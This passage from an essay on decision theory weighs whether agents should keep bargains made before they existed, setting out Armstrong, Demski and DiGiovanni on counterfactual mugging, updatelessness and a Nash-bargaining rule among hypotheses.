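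Armstrong supports this with a mugging that depends on arithmetic. Omega asks for the money because 17 × 19 = 323. For a second or two the agent hasn't done the calculation, so it could commit itself to paying while it is still unsure. Armstrong thinks it should obviously do the calculation instead. This isn't obvious if the agent is really unsure, because at even odds committing is worth $4,950 by his own standard. His verdict is right for a different reason. An honest Omega asks for money only if the product is 323, so the agent can infer the answer from the request before doing the calculation.

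An agent cannot change itself before it exists. In Armstrong's example, Omega tells a woman with values V that there was an even chance that somebody with radically different and stupid values, V′, would have been born instead of her. Does she have any reason to promote V′?

To see what a bargain would have been worth, suppose that whoever is born controls resources worth 10 by their own values. By giving up 1, they can produce something worth 5 by the other's values. V's expected score before the birth is then:

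- No bargain: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.
- Both would make the concession: ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 7.

The figures for V′ are the same, so two negotiators who didn't know which of them would be born would both agree. But the woman has been born, and her choice is between 9 and 10. Insurance against never existing, Armstrong writes, "always arrives too late". (If V′ were the exact opposite of V, there would have been no bargain to make, since any concession would cost one side whatever it gave the other.)

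The terms are also a problem because nobody negotiated them. She would have to work out which possible people were parties to the deal, how likely each was to be born, and what they would all have accepted as fair. If she and the holder of V′ reached different answers, each could make concessions that the other would never have agreed to.

Armstrong allows some exceptions. If Omega simulated both people before deciding which to create, and let the simulations negotiate, the woman may be unsure whether she is a simulation. Agreeing raises V by an average of 2.5 if she is, because the other person then concedes 5 in half the cases, and lowers it by 1 if she isn't. So she should agree if her probability of being the simulation is above 2/7. That probability is about 2/3, because Omega simulates her every time and creates her half the time.

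She might also live among many agents who have committed themselves to the universal agreement and punish anyone who breaks it. She should then comply if she would lose more than 1 from the punishment, but this ordinary reason to comply would apply equally to an agreement nobody should have made. Finally, the worlds where she never existed might be real, and she might care about them. Armstrong regards a deal with their inhabitants as ordinary acausal trade, in which agents who can't affect each other do each other favors because each can predict that the other will reciprocate. He sees no philosophical difference between another world and a part of our own universe too distant to influence.

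He adds, correctly, that an FDT agent which rejected the pre-existence deal would never want to change its mind. But an agent that came into existence already disposed to keep the deal, and whose values extended to the world where V′ was born, wouldn't want to change its mind either. It would score policies from the prior, where keeping the deal gets 7 and breaking it gets 5. The fact that a CDT agent would rewrite itself counts heavily against CDT, but neither of these agents would do so.

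Armstrong concludes that people needn't keep such bargains or build agents that do. This conclusion is too hasty for agents that have a builder. If a coin toss will determine which of two machines an engineer builds, and she cares about what happens either way, she can agree to the bargain before the toss and design both machines to keep it. It is too late for anyone to make the bargain only if the coin landed before anyone with a stake in the outcome existed.

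*Notes on can you control the past* gives an argument for placing an agent's first moment before its birth. It distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm. If Omega reasons accurately about what the algorithm would output, that counts as running it, even if Omega never simulates the whole person. Omega may do this long before she exists. How much of her goes into the algorithm depends partly on how she decides. She can let the wind on her face and her recent train of thought influence her decision, or she can reduce the problem to a simple, abstract one that a predictor could have considered in advance.

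This helps most if Omega made its forecast before the toss, as in the biased-coin case, because the algorithm then produced its answer while both outcomes were still possible. But suppose Omega would have made the forecast only after the coin had landed the other way. Then nobody in the actual world ran the woman's algorithm before she was born, and the bargain comes as late as Armstrong says. UDT requires her to pay in both cases, so its defenders can't base their argument on when the algorithm first ran.

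### Gains for whom?

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases that the argument about self-modification treats alike. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor from Newcomb's problem is a program so simple that the agent can work out what it forecast. An agent that does this treats the forecast as a known fact and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that chooses as it would have before working out the forecast takes one box and gets $1 million. Demski calls this all-upside updatelessness, because the agent that makes the choice is the one that gains.

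The counterfactual mugging is a case of mixed-upside updatelessness. The agent that pays loses $100, and any gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes is real. Whether paying has higher expected value than refusing depends entirely on the prior.

A reader objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both cases. The reader thought the difference was that the agent in the mugging exists whatever it does, while an agent facing a simple predictor can make its own situation impossible by choosing differently. Demski answered that ruling out possibilities by one's choice is certain to be an improvement in all-upside cases but is a gamble in mixed-upside cases. He also suspected that his distinction and the reader's could classify some cases differently.

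The cases about absent worlds bear him out. One way to apply his distinction is to compare the updateless choice with its rival in each possible world, assuming predictors who never err and a woman who would rather exist than not:

| Case | Updateless choice | Gain or loss in each world | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus's boxes | Take only Box B | +(v + 100) in the only world | All-upside |
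| The red button | Don't press | +1 if humanity flourishes, 0 if it dies out | All-upside |
| Dai's doomsday device | Press | +H on heads, 0 on tails | All-upside |
| The biased coin | Choose B | −1 on heads, +1 on tails | Mixed |
| A coin tossed before conception | Pay $100 | −$100 on tails, +$10,000 on heads | Mixed |
| An even chance of V or V′ | Concede | −1 if V is born, +5 if V′ is | Mixed |

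In the all-upside cases, the updateless choice is at least as good whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can object to it by disputing the prior. A woman facing Prometheus's boxes can still object that she already exists and would like the other $100, but if Prometheus never errs, no possible person takes both boxes, so she can't point to anyone who does better that way. In the mixed cases, she can point to a possible woman who exists because of a coin toss, keeps her $100, and is $100 richer than one who pays.

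Prediction errors can turn an all-upside case into a gamble. If Prometheus is wrong 1 time in 10, a few people who would take both boxes exist and get the extra money, so taking only Box B becomes a gamble on his being right. Not pressing the red button remains all-upside, because it never does worse than pressing, even when Omega is wrong.

Demski thinks it plausible that agents need separate mechanisms for the two types, with strong guarantees in all-upside cases and some compromise in mixed ones. The main difficulty with mixed cases is deciding what information the prior should include. Suppose Omega's bet depends on whether some very large number is prime. The agent could run many quick tests that hint at the answer, and Demski sees no clear rule for how many it should use before choosing its policy. If it uses too many, it has in effect updated, but with too few it may not understand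 the problem. Another participant imagined an Omega who asks for $1 and says it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4. An agent would have to pay if its prior gave that more than a 1 in 101 chance, but nobody thinks an agent should be so ignorant. The same question arises about an agent's existence, since a prior that leaves it out must also leave out much else that the agent knows.

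### Does a plan bind the person who made it?

Armstrong treats an agent as bound by its plans if it existed to make them. Anthony DiGiovanni denies that plans bind anyone, drawing on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, a person today and the same person tomorrow are two decision-makers. They mostly share their values but have different evidence, and neither point of view is privileged. Tomorrow's person should take account of today's only as she would any other agent she might need to coordinate with.

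This weakens the complaint that an updating agent makes plans and then loses out by breaking them. A woman who combines EDT with SIA in the Sleeping Beauty problem can accept a series of bets that is sure to lose her money. DiGiovanni replies that nobody chose the series as a whole, because a different decision-maker accepted each bet, doing what was best by her own evidence without fully controlling what the others did.

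DiGiovanni accepts that an earlier person should bind her later self if she really can, but then the binding determines what the later self does, and UDT isn't needed. Schwarz similarly describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer makes a decision. An intention that doesn't bind the later person has no more authority over her than one person's approval of a social norm has over everybody else.

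People do get their future selves to do unwelcome things, such as going to the gym, but DiGiovanni argues that the later self usually has her own reasons by then. Once she has set out, she finds it easier to work out than to turn back. He can't imagine a similar reason to leave $1,000 in a transparent box. Some might say the later person is choosing a policy, not an act, but he replies that the policy is best only from the point of view of someone who can't yet see into the boxes. Using that point of view assumes what UDT's defenders need to prove.

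DiGiovanni also responds to Joe Carlsmith's remark about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm in town if she didn't pay, so Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares the hitchhiker in town to a mother who finds her rescued child there with the driver. The driver, who is too frail to hurt anybody, demands that the mother burn $5. The mother wanted her child to survive as much as the child did, but that is no reason to burn the money now.

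DiGiovanni's point about existence doesn't depend on how the mother's case compares with the hitchhiker's, though many people will find the mother's easier because the hitchhiker accepted the ride. He observes that people appeal to losses over time to justify views about self-locating belief even when there was never an earlier self who would have wanted to bind the later one. Someone who thinks a person should always keep her own resolutions can accept this, because the woman whose conception depended on a coin never made one.

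Demski has given the best argument on the other side, though he had other critics in mind. He describes an agent found in nature as a large collection of parts and decisions that serve shared purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and its search for food keeps the rest of it alive. These parts and decisions don't normally work against each other, so good advice to an agent shouldn't set some of its decisions against others. CDT does this when an agent following it buys a contract on Monday to stop itself from doing what CDT will recommend on Tuesday. As a possible test, Demski suggests asking whether some other way of deciding would be better from the standpoint of at least one of the agent's decisions and worse from the standpoint of none.

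If an agent is a collection of decisions, DiGiovanni divides it too finely. Demski's argument also doesn't require the agent to have made a plan, so it could apply even to agents who were never in a position to make one, but it is weakest for them. The woman whose conception depended on a coin makes one relevant decision, when Omega asks for $100. On heads she decides nothing, and before the toss there was nobody to decide. Refusing makes none of her other decisions worse. The holders of V and V′ make separate decisions, but they have no shared purpose, so nothing makes them parts of one agent.

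Demski's second argument does apply to her. He proposes judging a way of deciding as an engineer would, by its average performance over a whole problem, including cases where a predictor consults it about a situation that never arises. By this standard, a woman who cares about everyone equally should pay, because paying is worth $4,950 more. But calculating the average requires a prior, and Demski counts this as a drawback of UDT because its defenders have yet to explain what an agent's prior is in real life. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs those plus some knowledge of causes.

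Demski also allows that an agent may refuse. An agent may care only about how things go in the real world, whichever that turns out to be. Such an agent learns something about what it values from how the coin landed, and it can turn down even an ordinary counterfactual mugging without any conflict between its decisions. Demski doesn't claim to have worked out all the details.

### Bargaining among hypotheses

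In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski had already proposed a rule for agents who are uncertain about their values or their prior. In his example, builders want a machine to learn whether humans value rainbows or puppies, which are equally likely. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. If the machine can soon find out which they value, acting on what it finds has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows has an expected value of only 50, so an updateless machine learns what humans value and provides it.

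Now suppose that each possible set of values also covers what the machine would have done if the other set had been the right one. *Geometric UDT* calls such values nosy neighbours. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200 = 100, and acting on the evidence is still worth 95, so the updateless machine makes rainbows even after it has learned that people love puppies. One reader thought it should, since rainbows are easier to make and neither set of values gives more weight to one universe than the other. Demski replied that if people do love puppies, making rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe.

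To prevent it, he treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent falls back on the policy that an updating agent would follow. Let E(π, H) be the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis H is true, and let π₀ be the fallback. With two hypotheses, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

(E(π, H₁) − E(π₀, H₁)) × (E(π, H₂) − E(π₀, H₂)).

With more hypotheses, the product has a factor for each. The rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. A reader noticed that a policy that is worse than the fallback under both hypotheses could get a high score, because two losses multiply to a positive number. So the rule must exclude any policy that is worse than the fallback under even one hypothesis. Rainbows everywhere would be 90 worse under the puppy hypothesis, so the rule excludes that policy and the machine makes whatever people value.

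In the blue-sky mugging, the hypotheses are that the sky is blue and that it is green. An updating agent refuses to pay, so refusing is the fallback. Paying loses $100 if the sky is blue and gains $10,000 if it is green. An agent following Demski's rule also refuses, because paying can only be worse than the fallback under the blue hypothesis. Demski notes that a policy chosen by his rule is also the best one under some prior, which he calls the fair prior to distinguish it from the agent's honest prior. Here the honest prior gives a green sky a probability of ½, but the agent acts as though it were at most 1/101.

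She does accept some such bargains. Suppose a second Omega asks for $100 under a green sky and would pay $10,000 under a blue one. Paying both Omegas gains her $9,900 under either sky, for a product of about 98 million, so she pays. But if she would never have existed under a green sky, nobody could ask her for money there, so the second Omega couldn't make its offer. A bargain between a hypothesis on which she exists and one on which she doesn't then brings no gain under the first, unless someone else in the world without her will do something in return.

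The holder of V′ would be such a person. If V and V′ each cover only the world where their own holder is born, each holder loses 1 by the deal and neither agrees to it. If both sets of values are nosy neighbours, meaning that they also cover the other holder's world, each holder loses 1 in their own world and gains 5 in the other. Each then has a net gain of 4, so both agree. This resembles Armstrong's exception for people who care about other real worlds, but here the rule depends only on what each set of values covers, not on whether the other world is real.

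The rule also handles the red button well. Suppose the fallback is to update and follow EDT, one of the options Demski suggests, which means pressing. With Omega wrong 1 time in 100, not pressing gains 0.99 on average if humanity flourished and 0.01 if it died out. Not pressing gains under both hypotheses, so the agent doesn't press, even though her fallback gets the case wrong. In general, the rule leads an agent to make the updateless choice when that choice gains under every hypothesis, and to refuse it when it can only lose under one of them.

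This protection has a serious drawback in the biased-coin case. An updating agent chooses A. Switching to B would mean a loss of 1 under the heads hypothesis and a gain of 1 under the tails hypothesis, so the agent stays with A, and humanity dies in 999 cases out of 1,000. The loss under heads is enough to rule out B, however improbable heads is. Demski considers weighting each factor by the probability of its hypothesis, but that doesn't help here, because the rule excludes B before any weighting.

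The result also depends on how the agent divides up her prior. If she treats the colour of the sky as ordinary uncertainty within a single hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $4,950, so she pays. Dividing the prior more finely also causes trouble if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Whatever helps one hurts the other, so the best they can both do is gain nothing. Every acceptable policy then scores zero, and the rule doesn't distinguish a policy that greatly benefits every other hypothesis from one that benefits none. Demski suggests that the policy might only have to suit a large enough coalition of hypotheses. The choice of coalition matters a lot in the blue-sky mugging, because leaving out hypotheses that can't gain would remove the blue-sky hypothesis and lead the agent to pay for the benefit of a hypothesis she knows to be false.

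### Two women under a blue sky

Suppose two women live under the blue sky. One grew up outdoors. The other spent her first twenty years in a windowless room. She heard about Omega's coin when she was nineteen, and would have been glad then to commit to paying. She has since gone outside, and Omega asks each woman for $100.

If self-modification is the only reason to pay, the second woman should pay and the first should refuse. Anyone who takes this view has to show why the women's histories matter, given that both now know and want the same things. That will be awkward for Armstrong, whose work on self-locating belief treats a problem's history as irrelevant. It is also hard to say when a human life begins in the relevant sense, since children know what colour the sky is years before they understand what a commitment is.

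DiGiovanni can treat the women alike, because neither should pay unless she has actually bound herself. He has to show that choosing well means choosing what is best by one's present evidence. He accuses his opponents of assuming the opposite, but his own standard is equally disputed. An agent that follows it will also keep paying for contracts to restrain its later selves.

Defenders of UDT treat the women alike too, and think both should pay. They can't appeal to what the first woman would once have planned, so they have to show that a ranking of policies from a point of view she never had gives her a reason to pay. They also have to say what that point of view leaves out. It must leave out the colour of the sky but keep the fact that the second prime number is 3. For someone who might never have been born, it must also leave out her existence but keep her values, because policies can't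 be ranked without them. In Armstrong's example, though, the same chance event determined both her existence and her values.
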